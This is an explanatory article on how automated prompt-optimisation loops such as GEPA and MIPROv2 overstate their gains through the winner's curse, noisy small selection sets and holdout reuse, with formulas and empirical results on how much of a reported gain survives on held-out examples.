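# Over-optimisation in automated AI pipelines, and when to stop decomposing a task

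## What does an automated optimisation loop do, and what does it mean to decompose a task?

An automated optimisation loop is a program that improves a piece of text or code by trial and error. It proposes a change, scores the result on a set of examples, keeps or discards the change based on the score, and repeats. Engineers run such loops on systems built around large language models, the text-generating models behind chatbots and AI agents. The artifact, meaning the text or code being revised, may be a prompt (the written instructions a model receives), the instructions for an agent that works through many steps with tools, a workflow that chains several model calls, or the criteria one model uses to grade another's answers.

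A prompt that suits one model can confuse another, so anyone who tunes prompts by hand must start over when the model changes. DSPy is an open-source framework for building programs out of model calls. Its tutorial *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA* begins with a poem-writing program whose only instruction is one line asking for a classical haiku. An automated optimisation loop turned that line into a long list of rules on syllables, imagery and tense, and the program's score rose from 78.1% to 90.1%. How much of that rise reflects better haikus rather than luck in the scoring depends on how the loop works and what it used each example for.

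Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, reduce all such systems to one step, which they call keep-if-better. The loop holds a current version, the incumbent, and replaces it with a candidate when the candidate scores higher on a finite set of examples.

### One round of GEPA

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is a loop that rewrites prompts. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested it on six tasks, including HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require information from more than one Wikipedia article. The program they optimised for HotpotQA searches Wikipedia, summarises what it finds, writes a second search query and then answers. Each step the model performs has its own prompt. The prompt for the second query began as one line telling the model to write a query from the question and the first summary.

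In each round, GEPA picks one version of the program from its pool, runs it on a minibatch of three examples, and records the inputs, intermediate reasoning and outputs. A feedback function supplied by the developer returns a score and a written comment for each example. For HotpotQA, the comment lists the relevant documents that the program has yet to find. GEPA then selects one of the program's prompts, rotating through them across rounds, and passes it to a language model with the records, scores and comments. This reflection model works out what in the prompt led to the failures and writes a new prompt.

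GEPA runs the revised program on the same three examples and discards it if its average score is no better. Otherwise, the program joins the pool and GEPA scores it on the whole selection set, the examples whose scores decide which candidate the loop keeps (many papers call this the validation set). For HotpotQA, the selection set had 300 examples. Scoring on it uses most of GEPA's budget. With Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA ran programs 6,871 times in total, enough for at most 22 full passes over those 300 examples.

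GEPA records which versions score best on each selection example. It drops any version that another one dominates, then picks the next version to rewrite at random from those that remain, favouring versions that lead on many examples. The remaining versions form the Pareto frontier, a term from economics for the options that no alternative beats on every measure. A prompt with a mediocre average can survive if it solves a few questions that all the others get wrong. Agrawal and colleagues found that a simpler loop, which always rewrites the version with the highest average, tends to stall because it finds one good strategy and uses the rest of its budget failing to improve it. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, sampling from the frontier raised the average test score by 12.4 points, against 6.1 for always rewriting the current best.

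GEPA uses the frontier only to choose which versions to build new candidates from. When the budget runs out, it returns the version with the highest average score on the selection set, so its final choice still follows the keep-if-better rule. The gains can be large even on questions that were not used in the optimisation. On such questions from HotpotQA, accuracy with Qwen3 8B rose from 42.3% to 62.3%.

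### Searching a fixed pool

MIPROv2 is a successor to MIPRO, which Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*. According to DSPy's documentation, it first runs the program on training examples and saves the successful runs as demonstrations, which are worked examples to paste into a prompt. A language model then writes candidate instructions using the demonstrations, summaries of the data and the program's code, and a random tip such as "be concise".

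The search then begins, and the pool of instructions and demonstrations stays fixed from this point. Each trial tests one combination from the pool. Bayesian optimisation picks the combination by fitting a statistical model to the scores so far. By default, a trial uses 35 examples. The combination with the best average is periodically tested on the full selection set, and the optimiser selects the one with the best full-set score. In Agrawal and colleagues' comparison, the pool held 18 instructions and 18 sets of demonstrations for each prompt, which gives 324 possible combinations for a program with one prompt and more than 100,000 for a program with two.

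GEPA bases each rewrite on an earlier one and on new failures, so it can reach wordings that nobody wrote at the start, but a rewrite can also keep the earlier version's mistakes. MIPROv2 can only recombine what it wrote at the start. Both choose their final version by its score on one finite selection set. Because that version was chosen for scoring best, its score is on average too high, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse.

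### Three roles for the examples

These systems divide their examples into three sets. The feedback set supplies the failures that the reflection model reads. Scores on the selection set determine which candidates are kept. The held-out set is used for neither purpose, so it can measure whether the artifact has improved. For HotpotQA, Agrawal and colleagues used 150 examples for feedback, 300 for selection and 300 as the held-out set. For competition mathematics, they had only 45 past problems for feedback, 45 for selection and the 30 problems from the 2025 contest as the held-out set.

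In their experiments the optimiser received scores on the selection set but had no direct access to its contents. The set still stops being a fair test, because the loop uses those scores to choose which version to keep. If twenty rewrites are equally good, their scores on a small set will still differ because each happens to suit some of the examples, and the loop will keep the luckiest one. That luck inflates the version's selection score, however often anyone checks it, and does not carry over to new examples.

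Hu and Tang use two terms for the resulting gap. Inflation is a single artifact's selection-set score minus its held-out score, while overstatement is the improvement on the selection set minus the improvement on the held-out set. In an invented example, the starting prompt scores 60% on the selection set and 61% on the held-out set, and the final prompt scores 75% and 66%. The final prompt's inflation is 9 points. The loop logs a gain of 15 points, but the true gain is about 5, so the overstatement is 10. Hu and Tang observed overstatement in the validation scores of both GEPA and MIPROv2.

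DSPy's guidance differs on how to divide scarce examples between feedback and selection. Its general guidance is to use 20% of the optimiser's data for feedback and 80% for selection, with at least 300 examples recommended, though 30 can be useful. Its GEPA documentation instead recommends the smallest selection set that still matches the real task, leaving as much data as possible for feedback. A larger selection set gives a steadier score, while a smaller one leaves budget for more rounds. If the developer supplies only one set, GEPA uses it for both feedback and selection and logs a warning that the prompts will overfit to it.

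### Why the score is noisy

The examples are a sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger population of possible questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on the fixed set of questions from accuracy across that larger population. Someone who optimises a prompt for future use nearly always wants to know its accuracy across the larger population.

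The standard error measures how far a score typically strays from the population value. For pass-or-fail items, with accuracy p on n items, Miller gives it as

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

An accuracy of 70% on 24 items has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 24) ≈ 0.094, or about 9 points. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes about 96 items and reducing it to one point takes 2,100.

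Even the error bars from this formula are somewhat too narrow on small sets. In simulations with 100 items, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 51% to 85% for 17 correct answers out of 24 (71%).

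A loop compares two versions on the same items, so items that both versions pass or both fail cancel out, which removes part of the error. The remaining error depends mainly on churn, the number of items whose result changes between the versions in either direction. Hu and Tang measured a variance of roughly 0.03 to 0.2 per item between an instruction and its rewrites. On 24 items, that gives a standard error of 3.5 to 9 percentage points on the difference.

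Models also give different answers to the same question on different occasions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise, as distinct from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software tasks, changing nothing between runs. The best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent and its settings. The variation persisted at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always choose its most probable next word. Results on individual tasks can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on one run of a task and 0.10 on another run of the same task.

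Running each item several times and averaging the results reduces prediction noise but not data noise. Miller calculates that when question difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Agrawal and colleagues ran each of the 30 contest problems five times, which reduces the prediction noise in their result but not the data noise from using only 30 problems.

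The grader can be a program for simple checks, such as counting the lines of a haiku, but developers often use another language model to judge open-ended answers. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three judge models assess the same material three times with identical settings. When the judges compared pairs of chatbot conversations, the most consistent one gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) collected ten ratings per answer from each of twelve judges. Even the most consistent judges gave a rating other than their most common one at least one time in five.

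Averaging a judge's repeated scores reduces the error from inconsistency, but it does not correct a judge that is consistently wrong. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore measures a judge's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with people. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that the choice among three judge models contributed 43.8% of the variance in the average score on a safety test, and adding more test items does not reduce that part of the error. In a loop with one fixed judge, this kind of error is a constant bias in the score.

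### Splitting steps and splitting criteria

Step decomposition means dividing a task into subtasks that a system solves separately, then combining the results. For example, someone who wants the population of the archipelago that a small Portuguese parish belongs to would first look up which archipelago it is, then its population. The HotpotQA program in the GEPA experiments follows this pattern. Another program in those experiments answers a request, then rewrites the answer in a separate step to satisfy constraints such as using a certain word at least three times.

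Criterion decomposition instead divides a judgement into narrower questions. The DSPy tutorial replaces the broad question "Is this a good haiku?" with eight narrow ones, which cover the number of lines, syllables per line, verbatim repetition of the inputs, first-person voice, adjectives, articles, tense and the balance of parts of speech. Researchers do the same when they rate a summary's coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance separately.

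Developers make both kinds of split while optimising. DSPy's guidance suggests considering extra steps when the first optimisation runs give disappointing results, and it advises breaking scores into components when writing feedback for GEPA. Developers then decide whether to keep each split, usually by checking results on the same small set of examples. On 24 items, a new step that corrects two answers and spoils none raises the score by about 8 percentage points. If the step were worthless and two answers changed between right and wrong by chance, both changes would be improvements one time in four.

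Splitting a task into more steps also gives the loop more prompts to tune. DSPy's preset budgets for GEPA grow roughly in proportion to the number of prompts, so the loop compares more candidates on a selection set that is no larger. Adding a criterion has a wider effect, because it changes the score that decides every later comparison.

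## How does keeping the best-scoring candidate turn noise into apparent progress?

The size of the winner's curse depends on how many candidates a loop compares, how noisy their scores are, and how much the candidates differ in real quality.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. If three options have equal value and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of one unit, the highest estimate will exceed the true value by 0.85 units on average, even though each estimate is unbiased. Real differences between the options reduce this overestimate, but slowly. With true values one unit apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and still overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 units on average. Smith and Winkler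 originally published 0.22 for that last figure and corrected it in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), after a reader found an error in their simulation.

Their remedy, according to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), was hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which pulls each estimate towards the group average, more strongly when the estimates are noisy. Hu and Tang apply the same reasoning to loops that rewrite prompts.

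### One round of selection

In Hu and Tang's model, a loop generates K candidates and compares each with the incumbent on the same n examples. An example counts as +1 if only the candidate gets it right, −1 if only the incumbent does, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the candidate's measured gain. Its true gain, Δ, is what that average would be over unlimited new examples.

The noise in this average comes from churn, meaning changes in the results on individual examples. If the results differ on a share q of examples, the variance per example is v = q − Δ², where Δ is the gain. This is close to q when the gain is small. The gain measured on n examples has variance e² = v/n. With v = 0.10, or about one changed result in ten, the standard error e is 7.9 percentage points on 16 examples and 2.0 on 256.

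All K candidates share part of this error because they are compared with the same incumbent on the same examples. If the incumbent happens to do badly on the set, every candidate appears to gain. The shared error changes how the candidates compare with the incumbent but not how they rank against one another. Their ranking depends on each candidate's own error, which has variance w/n, where w is half the per-example variance of the difference between two candidates. In Hu and Tang's runs, w was 44% to 60% of v, because rewrites of one prompt resemble each other more than they resemble the incumbent.

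The candidates also differ in real quality. The model assumes that their true gains follow a normal distribution with mean μ, the average effect of a proposed change, and standard deviation s. It assumes that the errors are normal too, and independent of the true gains. Within a round, the measured gains then have standard deviation

σ = √(s² + w/n).

The best-scoring candidate leads the round's average by σκ on average, where κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. To find how much of that lead is real, let h² = s²/σ², the share of the variance in measured gains that comes from real differences. Under the normal assumption, the same share of the winner's lead is real:

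true lead = h²σκ

overstatement = (1 − h²)σκ.

Animal breeders use this calculation, the breeder's equation, to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit. The shared error averages zero on a fresh selection set, so it does not appear in the second formula.

Suppose that v is 0.10, w is 0.05, s is 3 points and the loop writes four candidates per round. With 16 examples, the variance from a candidate's own error is 0.05/16 ≈ 0.0031, while the variance from real differences is 0.03² = 0.0009. That gives σ ≈ 0.063 and h² ≈ 0.22. The winner leads the average candidate by 6.5 points, of which about 1.5 are real and 5 are luck. Larger selection sets reverse the proportions:

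| Selection examples | h² | Winner's measured lead (points) | True lead (points) | Overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.22 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| 64 | 0.54 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 256 | 0.82 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.6 |

The 16-example version has the largest measured lead but the smallest real lead, so a developer who judges the loop by its log would prefer it. Even with perfect measurement, the real lead would be only 3.1 points, because the candidates differ by no more than that.

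A loop can use extra evaluations to test more candidates or to test each candidate on more examples. Testing sixteen candidates on 16 examples takes 256 evaluations, as does testing four candidates on 64 examples. With the values above, the true lead is 2.5 points with sixteen candidates and 2.3 with four, but the overstatement is 8.7 points with sixteen and 2.0 with four. Writing more candidates can therefore be a reasonable way to search, but it makes the loop's score a much less accurate measure of progress.

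### When is a measured gain worth accepting?

The true lead is the winner's advantage over the other candidates, so the winner may still be worse than the incumbent. Suppose the average candidate is 5 points worse than the incumbent. In the case with 16 examples, the winner's expected measured gain is −5 + 6.5 = 1.5 points, while its expected true gain is −5 + 1.5 = −3.5 points. A loop that accepts any positive measured gain would often accept this winner. Such averages are realistic, since only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round in Hu and Tang's runs improved on the incumbent.

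Accepting only candidates with a positive score selects for luck a second time. A single candidate that is truly 7.9 points worse than the incumbent, measured with a standard error of 7.9 points, appears to be an improvement about 16% of the time. When it does, its score overstates its true effect by 12 points on average, so the log shows an average gain of about 4 points for a change that loses almost 8.

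To judge a measured gain properly, the loop must take into account how good proposals usually are. With one candidate per round, its expected true gain is

μ + (measured gain − μ) × s²/(s² + e²).

The expected real gain is positive only if the measured gain exceeds −μe²/s², where μ is the average real gain from a proposal, e is the standard deviation of the measurement error, and s is the standard deviation of the real gains. If proposals do harm on average, this threshold is above zero, and it rises when the average harm is greater, the measurement is noisier, or candidates differ less in real quality. With several candidates, the same threshold applies to the winner if their measurement errors are independent. Accepting every positive measured gain is the best rule only if the average proposal neither helps nor harms (μ = 0).

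Suppose that μ is −2 points, s is 3 points and v is 0.10. The threshold is then 13.9 points on 16 examples and 0.9 points on 256. Because e² is v/n, both thresholds equal a net gain of −μv/s² ≈ 2.2 examples, so the candidate must gain at least three more examples than it loses, whatever the size of the set. If s is only 1 point, the required net gain rises to 20 examples, so no result on a 16-example set could justify a change.

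The shared error complicates the rule when a round has several candidates. In the case with four candidates and 16 examples, each point by which a candidate beats the others adds 0.22 points to its expected true gain. Each point by which the whole group exceeds its expected score adds only 0.05, because one unlucky result for the incumbent would make all four candidates look better.

Hu and Tang show that this rule gives the largest expected improvement in a single round if μ and s are known. They estimated μ and s in a separate pilot, where they also scored every candidate on a large set. In complete runs on a reused selection set, the thresholds calibrated from this pilot did no better than accepting every positive gain.

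The formula predicted the average overstatement of changes that loops accepted in their first round. Hu and Tang compared 72 such changes, across four combinations of model and task, with the prediction. The average overstatement was 9.1 points with 16 examples, against a predicted 9.0, and 3.2 points with 64 examples, against a predicted 3.8. The prediction was less accurate when a loop accepted its first change only after rejecting candidates in earlier rounds. With 16 examples, those changes overstated their gains by 6.3 points on average, against a predicted 9.6. Predictions for individual combinations could be several points off in either direction, so the formula is better for estimating the general size of the problem than for correcting a particular score.

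### Getting worse while every change reports a gain

When s is zero, all candidates are equally good or equally bad, and the threshold has no finite value. If they are all slightly harmful, any change the loop accepts is a mistake. The loop still accepts some, because the best of several noisy scores is often above zero. Hu and Tang show that if such a loop draws a fresh selection set in every round and accepts a change with probability p per round, its true performance falls by |μ|p per round on average.

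Suppose every rewrite lowers the true score by 2 points, the loop writes four rewrites per round, and v and w are 0.10 and 0.05 as before. With 16 examples, the best rewrite scores above the incumbent in about 71% of rounds, and the loop loses an average of 1.4 points per round. After ten rounds it has lost about 14 points, but its log shows about seven gains and no losses. With 256 examples, it accepts a rewrite in about 37% of rounds and loses an average of 0.7 points per round. The larger set doesn't stop the decline because the standard error at 256 examples is still about 2 points, the same size as the loss from each rewrite. Writing more candidates per round speeds up the decline, because the best of a larger group is more likely to score above the incumbent.

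This result applies only if the candidates remain equally harmful as the incumbent changes, although a worse incumbent would normally be easier to improve. The loop must also draw new examples each round, while most loops reuse the same selection set.

### How a lucky incumbent blocks later changes

When a loop reuses its selection set, the best-scoring candidate so far keeps the score that got it selected. Suppose a prompt with a true accuracy of 65% scored 75% on that set. A later candidate with a true accuracy of 69% has average luck and scores 69%. The loop rejects this real 4-point improvement because it looks like a 6-point loss.

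The error in a measured gain is the error in the candidate's score minus the error in the incumbent's. An incumbent whose score is inflated by 10 points therefore lowers every challenger's measured gain by 10 points, unless the challenger shares its luck. Challengers often share some of that luck, because a rewrite that keeps most of a prompt also keeps many of its answers. Hu and Tang call this possible barrier "lock-in". It acts as an unintended acceptance threshold that rises with the incumbent's luck.

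Their loops show the pattern that lock-in would produce. With 16 examples, the incumbent's inflation relative to the starting prompt's averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points in rounds 11 to 20. When the incumbent had already been through selection, the measured gains from accepted changes were too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 in the model for fresh sets. The incumbent's inflated score would reduce this overstatement, because a candidate must overcome the incumbent's luck before its own luck counts as a gain.

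It is less clear whether the barrier keeps out useful changes. In runs that also tested every candidate on 600 held-out examples, the share of candidates that appeared to beat the incumbent fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. The share that did better on the held-out examples fell only from 50% to 16%. But nearly all of these late improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, too small to distinguish reliably from zero with 600 examples.

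The barrier can also protect the loop from harmful changes. In one setting with 64 examples and three runs of each kind, Hu and Tang compared reusing a selection set with using a fresh one in every round. The loops with fresh sets accepted 33 changes in total, while those with a reused set accepted 16. However, the loops with fresh sets had a smaller held-out gain, 14.4 points compared with 21.3. Three runs is a small sample, and the loops with fresh sets also produced fewer valid candidates per round, but the result fits the theory because fresh sets remove the incumbent's advantage and let more harmful candidates through.

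### Why earlier scores weaken later ones

Reuse also undermines the usual statistical guarantee for a set of scores. Suppose someone writes down k candidates before seeing any of the n selection examples. The chance that at least one score differs from its true value by more than ε is then at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n).

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) starts from this bound, which combines Hoeffding's inequality with the union bound. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average of n independent results strays far from its expected value, and the union bound adds up those chances for the k candidates. The margin of error grows slowly as more candidates are tested. With 256 examples and 95% confidence, it is 8.5 points for one candidate, 12.7 points for 100 and 15.9 points for 10,000.

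Hoeffding's inequality applies to a candidate chosen independently of the examples used to test it. In an optimisation loop, the second candidate depends on the first one's score, and therefore on the same examples that will test it. Adding up the chances of failure over the candidates the loop tried does not solve this, because the loop would have tried different candidates with a different sample.

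In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated the problem using data with nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. Their procedure kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets, although no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% on new data. Each attribute that passed the holdout check had a small chance correlation with the labels in both sets, and the classifier combined these correlations.

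Blum and Hardt describe a similar attack on the public leaderboard of a prediction contest. The attacker submits k sets of random yes-or-no answers to n questions, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes the majority answer for each question. On average, the kept submissions match the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages into a larger one. The false gain grows in proportion to √(k/n), whereas the largest chance error in a list of candidates fixed in advance grows only as √((log k)/n). Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies the attacker's false gain by 10 and the fixed list's largest chance error by about 1.7.

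Both groups solve the problem by limiting how much information the scores reveal. Dwork and colleagues prove that earlier results that fit into b bits can multiply the chance of a later failure by at most 2 to the power b. Their Thresholdout algorithm compares a model's score on the training set with its score on the holdout set. If the two are close, it returns the training score. Otherwise it returns the holdout score with added noise. In the experiment on random data, it prevented the classifier from overfitting to the holdout set.

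Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of 5 points, the best score can improve at most about 20 times, so the whole history of reported scores can be described briefly. This limits the maximum error, which grows only with the cube root of log(kn)/n for k submissions and n examples, however the participant chooses the submissions. A typical prompt loop has far too little data for this bound to be useful. With 100 candidates and 256 examples, the bound is more than 50 points whatever the margin.

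The damage in practice is often much smaller than these constructions suggest. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a photo-rating contest on the competition website Kaggle, whose public leaderboard used 3,600 examples. The top entries' public scores differed from their scores on separate data by no more than chance would explain. Blum and Hardt suggest that one reason is that people who use a holdout set only to check whether a new version clearly beats the old one are effectively following the Ladder's rule.

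A keep-if-better loop comes close to that rule but has no margin, so even a difference of a single example can change which candidate it keeps. GEPA uses more of the score information, because it chooses which prompts to rewrite based on their scores on each selection example. But a prompt loop has far less freedom than an attacker who can submit any list of answers, because anything it gains from the scores must be expressed as instructions that a model can follow.

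### Can short prompts overfit at all?

A different kind of guarantee uses this restriction. PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") hold for all possible prompts at once, so it does not matter how a loop arrived at the one it chose. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, applied them to prompts. Before looking at the data, one assigns every possible prompt a probability, using a language model. This assignment is the prior. If the chosen prompt has prior probability P, then with probability at least 1 − δ

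true error ≤ measured error + √((log(1/P) + log(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1)).

The term log(1/P) penalises complexity. A long prompt full of odd exceptions has a lower prior probability than a short, natural instruction, so its penalty is larger. Because the prior in effect divides the permitted chance of failure among all prompts in advance, the bound still holds when earlier scores guide the search.

The bound mainly assumes that the examples are independent draws from the same population as future cases, and that the prior does not depend on the examples used to measure the error. A developer may use some examples to shape the prior, but then only the rest count towards n. A loop with separate feedback and selection sets could meet the second assumption by building its prior from the feedback set alone.

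Akinwande and colleagues obtained tight error bounds for image classifiers prompted with short descriptions such as "This is a dog". The search chose words one at a time to raise accuracy on labelled images. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the bound guaranteed an error of at most 32%, within 6 points of the error on test images.

With little data, the guarantee is much looser. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) optimised prompts for detecting hate speech, using 150 to 300 examples. They conditioned the prior on a short description of the task, which made relevant prompts more probable, and had the optimiser minimise the bound instead of the error. This produced the prompt "Is this hate speech?", with a guaranteed error of at most 46.8%, only slightly better than a coin toss for a yes-or-no question. Its error on test data was 11.2%.

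The same experiment shows how the penalty affects elaborate prompts. Optimising for accuracy alone produced a long question that listed race, religion and other characteristics. Its error was the lowest on the optimisation data, at 8.7%, but rose to 14.1% on test data. The bound on its error was 163%, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. The ordering is what we would expect from the theory, although the confidence intervals for the test errors overlap.

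Prompts from current optimisers are longer still. Suppose a prompt has 500 tokens, the word fragments that models read, and the prior gives each a typical probability of 37%. Then log(1/P) is about 500. With 300 selection examples, the formula above allows the true error to exceed the measured error by 92 points, and reducing that margin to 10 points would take about 26,000 examples. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) similarly concludes, from prompt length alone, that performance carries over to new data when the examples far outnumber the prompt's tokens, but may not when the two numbers are close. Two programs that GEPA produced in Hu and Tang's experiments were selected on 256 examples and had instructions of 755 and 2,151 words.

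Tighter guarantees need artifacts with shorter descriptions. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) fine-tuned models that classify answers as safe or unsafe, and compressed the changes to the models' weights. In one case, the changes took 80 bits when stored as coarsely rounded numbers, while the 500-token prompt above would need about 720. Their bound still holds if a developer chooses among several versions after seeing the data. Choosing among 16 versions adds only four bits, provided the list was fixed beforehand. The same mathematics would apply to a prompt, but only a very short one would benefit as much.

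A loose bound doesn't show that a prompt has overfitted, because it limits the error in the worst case, while Hu and Tang's model estimates the average error from selection. Both can be right. A plain prompt may work nearly as well on new examples as on a large selection set, and its score on a small set may still be several points too high. With 16 examples, the formula above gives even "Is this hate speech?" a margin of 89 points at the 90% confidence level that Madras and colleagues used.

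## How much of a reported gain survives on new examples?

The share of a reported gain that survives on new examples ranges from almost none to almost all, depending mainly on the size of the selection set and how much room the starting prompt left for improvement.

Hu and Tang made the most careful measurements, and they wrote down their hypotheses and design before starting their main runs. In each run, a small model rewrote its own instructions for 20 rounds. Each round, it received four of its mistakes and wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a selection set. The mistakes came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only which version the loop kept. Hu and Tang then compared the starting and final instructions on 600 held-out examples.

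The experiments used three tasks. In TREC, the model sorts questions into 50 types by the kind of answer required. In Banking77, it sorts messages from bank customers into 77 intents. GSM8K consists of grade-school maths problems. The models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), both very small by current standards. The experiments covered four combinations of model and task, each run with eight random seeds. All figures in the table are averages, in percentage points.

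| Model and task | Held-out gain, 16 selection examples | Held-out gain, 256 | Final inflation, 16 | Final inflation, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final prompt's selection score exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection examples, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance in the fourth, Banking77.

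The effect on real performance was less consistent. On TREC, the larger set led to a better final prompt in 15 of 16 paired runs. On GSM8K, the difference was only 1.6 points, with a standard error of 2.2. This is plausibly because a more accurate score helps only if there are good rewrites to choose from. In earlier runs that scored every candidate on held-out examples, the 1.5B model's first rewrites on average raised accuracy on TREC but lowered it on the other two tasks.

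Those earlier runs had also suggested that a loop could substantially reduce accuracy. With 16 examples and three seeds, accuracy on Banking77 had fallen by 5.4 points. This loss did not replicate in the pre-registered runs, where the average change was −0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.7, and four of the eight runs ended below their starting point. Selection scores in these runs rose by 12.5 points over the same 20 rounds, even though average accuracy did not improve.

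Hu and Tang also pooled these runs with others that used different acceptance rules, a stronger model for the rewrites, or a newer model. Across 151 runs with 16 selection examples, the average real gain was 6.2 points and the logged gain was 10.8 points higher, so only a little over a third of the reported gain was real. The share was about 60% with 64 examples and nearly 90% with 256. The 256-example figure comes from only 55 runs, all under a rule that accepted any positive gain, so the comparison is approximate.

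### When the starting prompt is already good

The pre-registered runs started from a single-sentence prompt such as "Classify the question." Such a weak starting prompt makes a loop look more reliable than it is, because almost any sensible rewrite is a large improvement, which can be detected even with a noisy score. When Hu and Tang repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model, accuracy on TREC rose by 37 to 39 points regardless of the size of the selection set, and roughly all of the gain came in the first round.

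Developers often start from a prompt that already works, so Hu and Tang restarted the loop from the final prompt of one of its earlier runs. They did the same with GEPA. The table gives the average gain over the new starting prompt, in percentage points.

| Optimiser and task | Selection examples | Reported gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-if-better loop, TREC | 16 | 14.8 | −1.5 |
| | 256 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
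| Keep-if-better loop, Banking77 | 16 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| | 256 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| | 256 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| | 256 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

With 16 examples, almost none of the reported gain survived on new examples. Few rewrites improved on the original prompts by much. On TREC, only 5% scored higher than the original, and the average rewrite scored 14 points lower. On Banking77, 45% scored higher, but only 5% by more than 2 points.

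On TREC, the share of GEPA's reported gain that survived on new examples depended on the starting prompt. With 16 examples and a one-sentence starting prompt, the reported gain was 38.8 points, of which 19.2 were real. With the strong starting prompt, it was 25.0 points, of which 1.6 were real. Both gains were overstated by about 20 points, but the share that survived fell from about half to about 6%. A developer therefore cannot use the share that survived from one gain to predict how much of the next will survive.

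These restarts are weaker evidence than the pre-registered runs. The loops had eight seeds, but Hu and Tang added four of them after seeing the results of the first four, and GEPA had only five. The gap between reported and real gains with 16 examples is large enough to be credible despite these weaknesses. The larger set also seemed to give better real accuracy, but that is less certain.

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) found a similar pattern with different software. Starting from a minimal prompt for HotpotQA, an optimiser called SkillOpt gained 15.6 points on its selection set but lost 3.2 points on held-out examples. In a pilot that began with a hand-tuned prompt, SkillOpt rejected all 20 edits it tried, and GEPA returned the starting prompt after 1,290 evaluations. However, both GEPA runs on a set of mathematics problems improved held-out accuracy.

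### Why GEPA found equally good prompts with a small selection set

The pre-registered loops ran for a fixed number of rounds, so a run with 256 selection examples used sixteen times as many evaluations as a run with 16. GEPA instead fixes the number of program runs, so it can test fewer versions when the selection set is larger.

Hu and Tang ran GEPA with Qwen3.5-4B performing the task and a 27-billion-parameter model writing the prompts. At 1,000 program runs, GEPA with 256 selection examples had found only three candidates on TREC, and its reflection model had written about a tenth as many rewrites as with 16 examples. The real gain was almost the same, at 18.9 points compared with 19.2. More than twice the budget did not separate them:

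| Selection examples | Programs found | TREC: reported | TREC: held-out | Banking77: reported | Banking77: held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 91 | 45.0 | 18.5 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| 64 | 32 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 11.2 | 1.3 |
| 256 | 9 | 17.0 | 19.0 | 4.5 | 0.8 |

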